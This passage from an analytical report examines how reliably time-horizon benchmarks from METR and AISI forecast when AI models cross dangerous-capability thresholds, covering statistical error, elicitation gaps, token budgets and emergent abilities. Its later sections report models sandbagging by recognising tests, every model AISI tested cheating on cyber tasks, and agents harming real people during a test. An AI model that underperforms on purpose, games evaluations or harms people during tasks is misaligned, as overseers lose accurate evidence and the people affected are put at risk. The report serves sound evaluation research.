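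The threshold is usually the biggest difficulty, because the formula needs a number of hours and most companies define their thresholds in words. For example, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI. This threshold concerns the whole company's pace, so no particular horizon corresponds to it. Thousands of copies of a model with a 40-hour horizon might be enough to meet it, while a model with a 400-hour horizon might not be if the company lacks the computing power to run the experiments the model proposes.

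Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons fits the time-horizon scale even less well, because it concerns how much a model helps a person with a basic technical background, and a time-horizon test doesn't involve such a person. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks comes closer, since someone could time experts as they break into a system. But that threshold depends on how many well-defended systems a model can attack and whether it needs human help, neither of which is a length of time.

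A company can ask experts to translate the sentence into hours, but their disagreement adds uncertainty to the date. Suppose one expert thinks a 32-hour horizon would be enough for the harm in question, another says 128 hours and a third says 512. With the example series, these estimates give central lead times of 4, 12 and 20 months. That spread is wider than the 95% range from measurement error, and more testing would not narrow it.

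The experts would also have to agree on what a horizon of several weeks means. Cotra points out that people can rarely split a one-hour task, but can usually break a month-long project into parts. If AI agents could divide work that well, a model that reliably did 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size, and a 128-hour threshold would come too late. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a project well takes a good deal of skill and context.

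The lead time also depends on whose tasks the threshold refers to. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons across economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with figures extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the November rate, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing more slowly than the chart would predict. The exact ratios deserve little weight because they rely on extrapolation. But a company that sets its threshold by its own researchers' work, and then measures progress on METR's tidier tasks, could expect models to cross the threshold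 more than a year before they do. It could measure progress on its researchers' work instead, but much of that work depends on judgement, and METR does not yet have enough results on tasks of that kind to fit a trend.

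## How much of a change in scores is chance?

Even when software marks every task, a company that repeats a test on the same model will rarely get the same score. The model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and a different but equally reasonable set of tasks would also change the score. Time horizons are also subject to error in the times humans take, which define each task's length, and in the curve that analysts fit to the results. Running the model more often reduces only the error from varying attempts, which is usually not the largest.

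### Ten attempts at one attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* includes results from "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, undefended company network. The model starts with access to the network. A late version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

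Ten attempts per model are too few to show that Mythos Preview is twice as good as GPT-5.5, even though it succeeded six times and GPT-5.5 three times. Allowing only for chance variation between attempts, the 95% range for the true success rate is about 31% to 83% for Mythos Preview and about 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally able and their nine successes were split between them at random, a gap of three or more would occur about 37% of the time. Testers would need about 40 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 60% from one of 30%.

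A run of failures is even easier to misread. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.74^10 ≈ 0.05. Zero successes in 10 is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, and an attacker who made ten attempts with such a model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If a model fails all n attempts, the highest rate that testers cannot rule out at 95% confidence is:

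highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

It takes 59 straight failures to bring this figure down to 5%, and about 300 to bring it down to 1%.

Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, three attempts would all fail about a third of the time. With more attempts, testers could estimate the model's success rate on these two networks more precisely, but they would not learn how it does on others. AISI leaves both networks out of its time-horizon estimates because two are too few.

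### More runs or more tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. When a model attempts n independent tasks once each and passes a share p of them, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so a model that passes 50 of 100 tasks has a range of about 40% to 60%. A rise from 50% to 56% on 100 tasks could easily be due to chance. Other gains are far too large for chance to explain. In 2025, OpenAI's score on a capture-the-flag test rose from 27% to 76% between two models. Even if that test had contained only 20 challenges, the rise would have been more than three times its standard error.

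Miller splits the error into a part that repeated attempts can reduce and a part that they can't:

variance of the score = (V + W/K)/n

The variance is the square of the standard error. V measures how much the model's true success rate differs from task to task, W measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same task, and K is the number of attempts at each task. Raising K reduces only W's contribution, while raising n, the number of tasks, reduces both. In Miller's example, the model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes V 1/12 and W 1/6. With those values, the standard errors are:

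| Tasks | Attempts at each task | Total runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 6 | 600 | 3.3 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.9 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 |

A single attempt at each of 400 tasks gives a more precise score than any number of attempts at 100 tasks. Miller also advises against making the model's answers less random just to steady the scores. In one example, doing so triples the part of the variance that repeated attempts cannot remove.

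METR's agent tests probably benefit even less from repetition. When a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that this figure would be about 60% if the attempts were independent and had the success rate that METR's type of curve predicts for the task's length. A model that has passed a task five times will probably pass it a sixth time, so the sixth run adds little information.

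Extra runs are still the easiest improvement to make. METR could in principle finish all its runs on a model in about a day, though checking and restarts usually extend this to a week or two. Long new tasks cost much more. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that having one person complete a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, if it could find a programmer willing to spend that long on it.

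### Related tasks and paired comparisons

The simple formula gives a range that is too narrow when tasks come in related groups. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions on one passage provide less information than ten on separate passages. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which account for how closely scores within a group move together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. About a ninth as many unrelated questions would give the same standard error. On a mathematics test that repeats questions in many languages, the correction nearly doubled the standard error.

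Tests of dangerous capabilities can have the same problem, for instance if a company writes five variants of one cyber challenge and counts them as five tasks. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and METR resamples whole families when it calculates its ranges. Many testers are probably less careful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical testing pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The correct ranges would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the reported ones.

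When a company compares two models, it can remove some of the error by giving both the same tasks. Models tend to agree on which tasks are hard, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference between them. Miller therefore recommends working out the difference on each task and then averaging the differences. If r is the correlation between the two models' scores across tasks, the standard error is:

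standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Suppose each model's score has a standard error of 3.3 points. If the models take separate sets of tasks, the correlation r is zero, and a gain must exceed about 9 points before it is unlikely to be chance. If they take the same tasks and r is 0.5, a gain of 6.5 points is enough. A company can therefore measure progress more precisely by running its previous model on the current tasks, without writing any new ones.

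In January 2026, METR compared its old and new testing software by running five models on the same tasks with each (METR, 2026). The models' estimated horizons changed by between 5% and 35%. For OpenAI's o3, the estimate fell from 94 minutes (95% range 49 to 171) to 78 minutes (39 to 150). The task-by-task comparison showed that o3 and GPT-4o had done better with the old software by more than chance would explain, which o3's ranges alone would not reveal because they overlap almost entirely. More runs would not have removed the difference, because it came from the test setup.

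### How much METR's own choices matter

In March 2026 METR published an analysis of how sensitive its time horizons are to its choices of tasks and statistical methods. The choice of tasks mattered most. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to about 30 hours, and METR estimates that the resulting error is often a factor of two in either direction. Its published ranges include this error and the variation between attempts, but not errors in human timing or the effect of choosing a different curve.

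About 15% of METR's task suite is public, so developers could have trained their models on those tasks. As a check, METR recalculated the models' 50% horizons without them. Most changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, of which the suite includes only five. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can change a model's horizon.

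Human timings are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks rely on an expert's estimate because METR had no valid human time. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, since errors that lengthen a task's time also move it up the list. METR's rough correction for timing errors lowers the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

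ErnestScribbler's November reanalysis found an error in the opposite direction. METR bases a task's length only on successful human attempts, so a task that most participants failed can look easier than it is. Accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%. It is therefore unclear whether the correct adjustment would raise or lower the horizons.

A few failures on very short tasks can also raise a model's estimated 50% horizon. The fitted curve implies that a capable model almost never fails such tasks, but real models occasionally do, and those failures flatten the whole curve. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as passes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

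METR also found a mistake in its curve fitting. Regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme fits, had made every curve too shallow. Correcting this in March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models.

The table converts METR's figures into months of lead time, assuming a doubling time of four months:

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the crossing date |
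|---|---|---|
| A different choice of tasks | between half and double | up to 4 months later or earlier |
| Leaving out public tasks (Opus 4.6 only) | 40% lower | 3 months later |
| Other reasonable curves | up to 35% lower | up to 2.5 months later |
| Correcting for noise in human times | about 30% lower, possibly 0 to 60% | 2 months later, possibly 0 to 5 |
| Correcting the regularization mistake | up to 20% lower | up to 1.3 months later |

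The effects overlap, so adding up these months would exaggerate the error. METR found that reasonable changes to its method generally left horizons within the published ranges. Most of these changes lowered the leading models' horizons, so a company relying on the original figures would be more likely to prepare too early than too late.

A company that sets its threshold at 80% reliability has less protection, because fitting a different reasonable curve can double the 80% horizon for recent models. METR's curve has too few adjustable parameters to fit the top and bottom separately, so a model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon (METR, 2026).

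### When models pass the longest tasks

Saturation makes the uncertainty range lopsided. Once a model passes nearly all the long tasks, the results still give a minimum for its horizon but little evidence of how much longer it might be.

AISI has reached this point with its set of narrower cyber tasks, which it uses to estimate time horizons. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 passed five of them on every attempt, even though AISI had limited the amount of text the models could process. AISI reports very large upper error bars for both models.

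METR had similar trouble with an early version of Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, so METR did not consider the estimate reliable enough for precise comparisons or extrapolation. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was also fragile. He recalled it as about 14.5 hours and said it might have been 8 or 20 with one task more or fewer in the suite.

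The lopsided range matters to a board because it extends further towards an early crossing of the threshold than a late one. Suppose the company in the example series, with its 128-hour threshold and four-month doubling time, measured a horizon of 16 hours with Mythos Preview's range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Its lead time would be 12 months at 16 hours, about 16 months at 8.5 hours, and only about 5 months at 55 hours. More attempts at the same tasks would barely narrow the range, because the model would keep passing them.

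Adding longer tasks can reduce the uncertainty. When METR did this in January, the top of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

### Is the slope more reliable than the level?

The growth rate is usually better established than any one model's horizon. In January, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% range of 107 to 161 days, or roughly a fifth either way. The range for Opus 4.5's horizon was much wider, from about half the central estimate to more than double. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, errors in human timing also changed the doubling time far less than the horizons.

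Much of the reason is that an error shared by every model, such as overestimating how long all the tasks take humans, moves the trend line up without making it steeper. An error in one model's horizon tilts the line, but less when the line covers many models over a long period. Suppose a company has tested five models, six months apart, whose horizons double every four months. If it overestimates the newest model's horizon by a factor of two, the fitted doubling time falls only to about 3.5 months. With three models, three months apart, the same mistake would cut it to 2.4 months.

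Nguyen and Fithian's statistical critique, from October 2026, mostly supports trusting the slope of METR's trend more than the level of its estimates. They replaced METR's straight-line relation between task length and difficulty with a flexible curve. This moved some GPT-4-era models outside METR's published 95% ranges but hardly changed the fit for the strongest models. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human hours. Once rescaled, those scores almost exactly matched METR's plotted horizons, so the growth does not depend on taking the hours literally.

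*How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, argues that the steady doubling follows almost automatically from the logistic curve, since each extra task a model solves keeps it on the trend. The curve may well explain why solving a longer task multiplies the horizon instead of adding a fixed number of hours, but it does not determine how soon the next model will solve that task. If progress slowed, the same method would show a longer doubling time.

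Agreement between METR's two task suites is weaker support for the slope than it looks, because the suites are not independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that they share 155 tasks. A flaw in those tasks would affect both trend lines.

Errors that grow with task length can also distort the slope. The regularization mistake was one, because it inflated recent models' horizons more than earlier ones. ErnestScribbler identifies another possible error, which the available data could not test. METR may have assigned its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between length and difficulty could also change for tasks longer than roughly 30 hours, the limit of the old suite.

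Even an accurate slope may not hold in the future. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons on its cyber tasks were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that they had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and leaving out any one model changed that only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even this faster trend. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data. The curves fitted about equally well and were similar for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

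A board can trust the slope of a trend more than the level of the scores when the trend covers several models tested on the same tasks and most of those models score well below the maximum. It should trust the slope much less if the slope depends on two or three recent models, or if the newest models pass nearly every task.

Errors in the current horizon also matter more, relative to errors in the doubling time, as a threshold gets closer. If the threshold is ten doublings away at four months each, a 20% error in the doubling time moves the estimated crossing date by eight months, while a factor-of-two error in the current horizon moves it by four. If it is three doublings away, the same error in the doubling time moves the date by only 2.4 months, but the error in the horizon still moves it by four. A company nearing a threshold would therefore gain more from writing and timing new tasks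 of about the threshold's length than from fitting the trend line more precisely.

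## Do the tests show what a model can really do?

Adding tasks and repeating runs reduce chance error, but they do not make up for weak elicitation. A model that runs out of computing budget halfway through every long task will fail those tasks however many times the test is run. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the model could do with better elicitation. Chance can raise or lower a score, but poor elicitation mostly lowers it, because testers can easily miss an ability the model has and can seldom bring out one it lacks. A company could therefore run a test thousands of times and get a very narrow uncertainty range that lies entirely below the model's true ability.

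### How much a token limit hides

The best evidence of how far tests understate models' abilities comes from AISI's cyber tests. Testers usually measure an agent's budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. For its time-horizon estimates, AISI stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges that this understates what they can do, and said in May 2026 that without the cap, models passed so many tasks that it could not calculate a horizon. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, which simulate attacks on whole networks, and expects that models, especially recent ones, would do better with more.

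AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July) re-estimates the horizons with larger token budgets. At 80% reliability, the leading models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A sevenfold difference is about 2.8 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, the budget alone would move the date when a trend crosses a threshold by about 11 months. The 14-hour figure is probably rough, because in May the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours.

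Larger budgets matter so much because longer tasks use more tokens. AISI compared token use with human working time on 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Even the successful runs that used the fewest tokens needed thousands for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for one that takes an hour. AISI estimates that week-long work would need billions. A fixed budget therefore tends to run out on the longest tasks first. "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The relationship is loose, though, since Mythos Preview had a perfect record on the longest tasks in the narrower suite within the cap of 2.5 million tokens.

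AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests it ran in parallel with the security company Irregular. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Older models gained less from a bigger budget because they tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from mistakes. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. A company that saw only the 5% result could think the model was well short of a threshold it had already crossed.

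The pattern extends beyond cybersecurity, though not to every field. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from three generations the same scaffold and token budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software engineering results by about 25%. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

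McFadyen and colleagues kept their methods simple, so even these scores are minimums. But in all the cyber runs and half of the others, they made the task easier by having software tell the model whether its answer was correct and letting it try again. Someone attacking a computer system often gets the same feedback, since a break-in either works or fails, but someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus may wait weeks to learn whether they worked.

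Extra budget can also fail to help or make results worse. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' results level off after a certain amount of work and often get worse if the agents continue. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised scores unevenly on Cybench and brought no meaningful improvement on a test of cyber defence. A company therefore has to measure the gap separately for each test.

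### Tools, refusals and later versions

Weak tools can lower a score as much as a small budget. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three different scaffolds on general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points. Opus, the strongest Anthropic model tested, gained the most on these tasks, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The 28-point figure is uncertain because it falls to 14 if runs interrupted by a software fault count as failures, and because one scaffold came with different tools. Starace also cites a 2025 result by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 33% of a set of software repairs with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation.

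Weak tools and small budgets can both make a test understate what a model can do, and their effects partly overlap. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models scored much higher with the Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2 under the standard time limits, but most of the difference disappeared when the models had more time. If a company estimated the effects of tools and budget separately and added them together, it would probably overstate the gap between the model's test score and its real ability.

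Researchers have known for years that a finished model can become much more capable without retraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques such as better prompts, scaffolding and tool use. Most improved scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, a small amount of extra training, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on certain agent tasks, elicitation made much more difference than the model version.

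Refusals also lower scores, because a model that declines to attack a computer system fails the test even if it knows how to do it. AISI avoids this by testing some models with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run on its hardest range, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The results are relevant to what someone could do by stealing a model or getting around its safeguards, but they do not describe what an ordinary user can get from these models.

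Outside testers often lack this kind of access. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) suggests having a person help the agent past refusals and technical faults when testing the upper end of its ability. This takes too much work to do for hundreds of tasks, so it is better suited to checking a few important ones than to producing a trend.

A test result can also go out of date because the developer keeps training the model. Testers receive a checkpoint, a version saved at one point in training, and a later checkpoint may be stronger. The Decoder reports that an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and a later one in 6 of 10. That difference could easily be chance, but only the later checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower". A company that tests an early checkpoint months before release should also test the final one,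 so that its chart shows the ability of the model people use.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that frontier models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. A model that recognises a test may still do its best, but if it holds back, larger budgets and better tools might not reveal the hidden ability. If newer models recognise tests more often and hold back as a result, the elicitation gap will also grow.

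Testers have some ways to check whether a model is deliberately underperforming. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that this was unlikely. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. The reasoning review depends on the model's written reasoning reflecting how it reached its answers.

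The pattern of right and wrong answers can provide another clue. For example, a model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones deserves a closer look. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows that statistical analysis of such patterns can detect naive sandbagging. The method may work less well on tests of dangerous abilities, because the paper's data came from tests of how safely models behave. It might also miss a model that underperformed skilfully.

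Testers can also fine-tune a model on the task to try to bring out its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work when people can supply good solutions as training examples, such as known security flaws. It would not work for abilities beyond those of any human expert, because nobody could write the examples.

Some errors raise scores instead. All five frontier models that AISI tested for cheating on cyber tasks cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). A model that finds an unintended shortcut gets credit for an ability it may not have. METR also found many cases of cheating by GPT-5, so testers need to read the records of successful runs as well as failed ones. For chemical and biological tests, it is unclear whether results overestimate or underestimate the risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report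 2026*. Those tests generally examine one AI tool at a time, whereas real work might involve several. The claim that scores are usually too low is therefore best supported for cyber and software tasks.

### How the gap changes a trend

The example series, with its threshold of 128 hours, shows how much depends on whether the gap changes. Suppose the company's tests show a horizon that rose from 2 to 16 hours over the past year, while better elicitation would now give 32 hours. The table compares a gap that has been twofold all year with one that grew from nothing to twofold:

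| | Tested horizon | True horizon, constant gap | True horizon, growing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months ago | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 months ago | 4 hours | 8 hours | 5 hours |
| 4 months ago | 8 hours | 16 hours | 13 hours |
| Now | 16 hours | 32 hours | 32 hours |
| Doubling time | 4 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| Lead time | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months |

A constant gap, like any error that all the models share, shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. It therefore shortens the lead time by the same amount however far away the threshold is. In the example series, a twofold gap shortens it by four months and a fourfold gap by eight.

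A growing gap also hides acceleration. In the example, the true horizon doubled four times during the year, but the tests captured only three doublings. AISI's capped tests seem to have had this problem. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An increase of that size would cut a four-month doubling time to two and a half months. The exact percentage is uncertain because it depends on horizons close to the limit of AISI's suite, but recent progress clearly looks faster with the larger budget.

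A sudden improvement in elicitation looks like a jump in ability. Suppose the gap has been twofold all year, and the company adopts a better scaffold just before it tests its newest model. Its results would be 2, 4, 8 and then 32 hours. A line fitted through them gives a doubling time of about 3.1 months and a lead time of about six months from the latest result, while the true figures are four months and eight months. The company would be right to raise its estimate of the current horizon, but progress would not have sped up.

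METR's original trend may contain a mild version of this error. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the scaffolds for two of its models and put less effort into the rest.

### Keeping two series

A company can deal with much of this by keeping two series of results. In the first, testers use the same tasks, prompts, tools and token budgets every time, which makes it better for comparing models. In the second, they use the best elicitation available when they test each model, which gives a better estimate of how close the newest one is to the threshold. If the second series rises faster than the first, directors should not rely on the longer lead time the first one suggests.

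The fixed series should cover more than one token budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models over the same wide range of budgets. This need not require a separate run for each budget. If testers run a model with 50 million tokens and log the token count at which it solves each task, they can count how many tasks it had solved by 2.5 million or 10 million.

Testers need a stronger setup for some threats than for others. One company framework that Stelling and colleagues reviewed calls for matching the resources spent on elicitation to those of the people who might misuse the model. A modest budget and ordinary tools may be enough to test a threshold for misuse by novices, but for one involving state hackers, testers would need specialists and a much larger budget, and might still fall short.

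Testers also have to avoid reporting the luckiest of many runs. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) argues that ordinary tests understate what models can achieve, but simply combining results across models or runs can overstate it because of noise. Testers can largely avoid this overstatement by choosing the best setup with one batch of runs and reporting its score on a new batch.

Computing costs are small for a frontier company. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would therefore cost about $3,600 per model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. Staff time probably costs more, since skilled engineers may need weeks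 to tune a scaffold.

Whenever the company improves its elicitation, it should retest some older models with the new setup. If their scores rise as much as the newest model's, the jump on the chart came from the change in testing. If their scores barely change, the newest model is probably better at using the new setup, which is a real gain in ability. Retesting takes time away from work on the next model, but two or three older models may be enough to tell which happened.

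Sometimes testers change the setup for reasons unrelated to elicitation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents with internet access took action against real people during a cyber test. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming most of its work around the start of October. A model tested under the new controls could score lower just because it has fewer tools. Companies should mark a change like this as a break on their charts, and nobody should fit a trend line across it unless testers have run some of the same models under both setups.

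### Is an allowance for the gap guesswork?

Even the best available elicitation will miss some of what a model can do, so a company can add a stated allowance to its results. If it expects that better methods would double its newest model's horizon, it subtracts one doubling time from the lead time. OpenAI made this kind of allowance, without giving a number, when it said in August that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra.

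The objection is that any such allowance is a guess. Barnett and Thiergart point out that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation is as good as it could be. The measured effects of a larger budget range from nothing on HealthBench to sevenfold on AISI's cyber tasks. With a four-month doubling time, that range would shorten the lead time by anywhere from zero to 11 months. An executive who wanted to avoid an expensive security programme could choose a small allowance, and directors would have trouble showing that it was too small.

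Leaving out the allowance means assuming that the gap is zero, which AISI's results show can be badly wrong. A company can also base the allowance on how much its testers' best results for each past model improved in the year after the first test. If horizons typically rose by half, the allowance would be 0.58 doublings, or a little over two months in the example series. It should be larger if the newest model's scores are still climbing at the largest budget that testers tried. Setting the method before the results come in would make it harder to choose a convenient number.

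The company can also test its elicitation procedure directly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes trying the procedure on a reference model known to have the ability, to see how often the procedure detects it. Suppose directors think there is a 50% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that the procedure never reports an ability that is absent. If the procedure detects the ability 90% of the time when it is present, a negative result lowers the chance to about 9%. If it detects the ability only half the time, a negative result lowers the chance to about 33%.

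This check is less reliable if the new model recognises tests and the reference model does not. The 90% would then be too high for the new model by an unknown amount. An allowance based on past improvements has the same weakness, since it covers only abilities that testers eventually found. The allowance may be good enough for misuse, where the danger is limited to what people can get a model to do. It is much less reassuring about a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester had found. A company should therefore tell directors that its allowance covers budgets, tools and later checkpoints, and report any evidence of deliberate underperformance separately.

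## Do dangerous abilities arrive gradually or in jumps?

Any estimate of lead time depends on ability growing steadily enough to extrapolate. If a dangerous ability is absent from one model and fully present in the next, better elicitation of the first model will not reveal it. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how often this happens. Many of the reported jumps came from scoring that gives no credit for partial success, so a company can see those coming by measuring partial success. Other jumps seem to be real, and some of the largest have coincided with changes in how companies train their models.

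### The debate over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In the paper's examples, scores stay close to random guessing as models grow, then rise well above it. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as three-digit addition, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until their training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much. Because the smaller models' scores were flat, nobody could have predicted either threshold by extrapolating from them.

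Expert judgement did not always do better. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on a test of what words mean in context, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the same test with the same basic design and about eight times the compute.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced most of these jumps to how the tests were scored. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives a point only if the model's answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. If a model gets each token of an L-token answer right with probability p, its chance of an exact match is roughly p^L. For long answers,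 this chance stays near zero until p is high and then climbs steeply.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers measure it. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they added many more problems, even the smallest models scored above chance, so the earlier zeros partly reflected small tests. The researchers also created jumps in image models, for example by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a group correctly. They concluded that the reported emergent abilities might well be a product of the analysis, though they did not rule out such abilities.

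Wei and colleagues had already found this explanation incomplete, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long, exact answer. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. For LaMDA, the jumps they examined disappeared when they used the Brier score, which depends on the probability the model assigns to each option.

Scoring with partial credit can also mislead. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. Only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. A smooth curve of token errors may therefore be poor evidence of whether a model can add.

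Some jumps remain even when tests are scored on a continuous scale. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Scores improved from the start on eight of the 12 tests. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually. The researchers found the same threshold when they used continuous measures on the two exam tests. A company that tested often enough would have seen the climb begin, but would not have known in advance when it would.

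Chance in training can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of very small models at each size, identical except for their random starting points. Near the size at which an ability usually appeared, the models split into a group that had learned it and a group that had not, even when scored on a continuous scale. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size, but a single series of increasingly large models could still jump from one group to the other.

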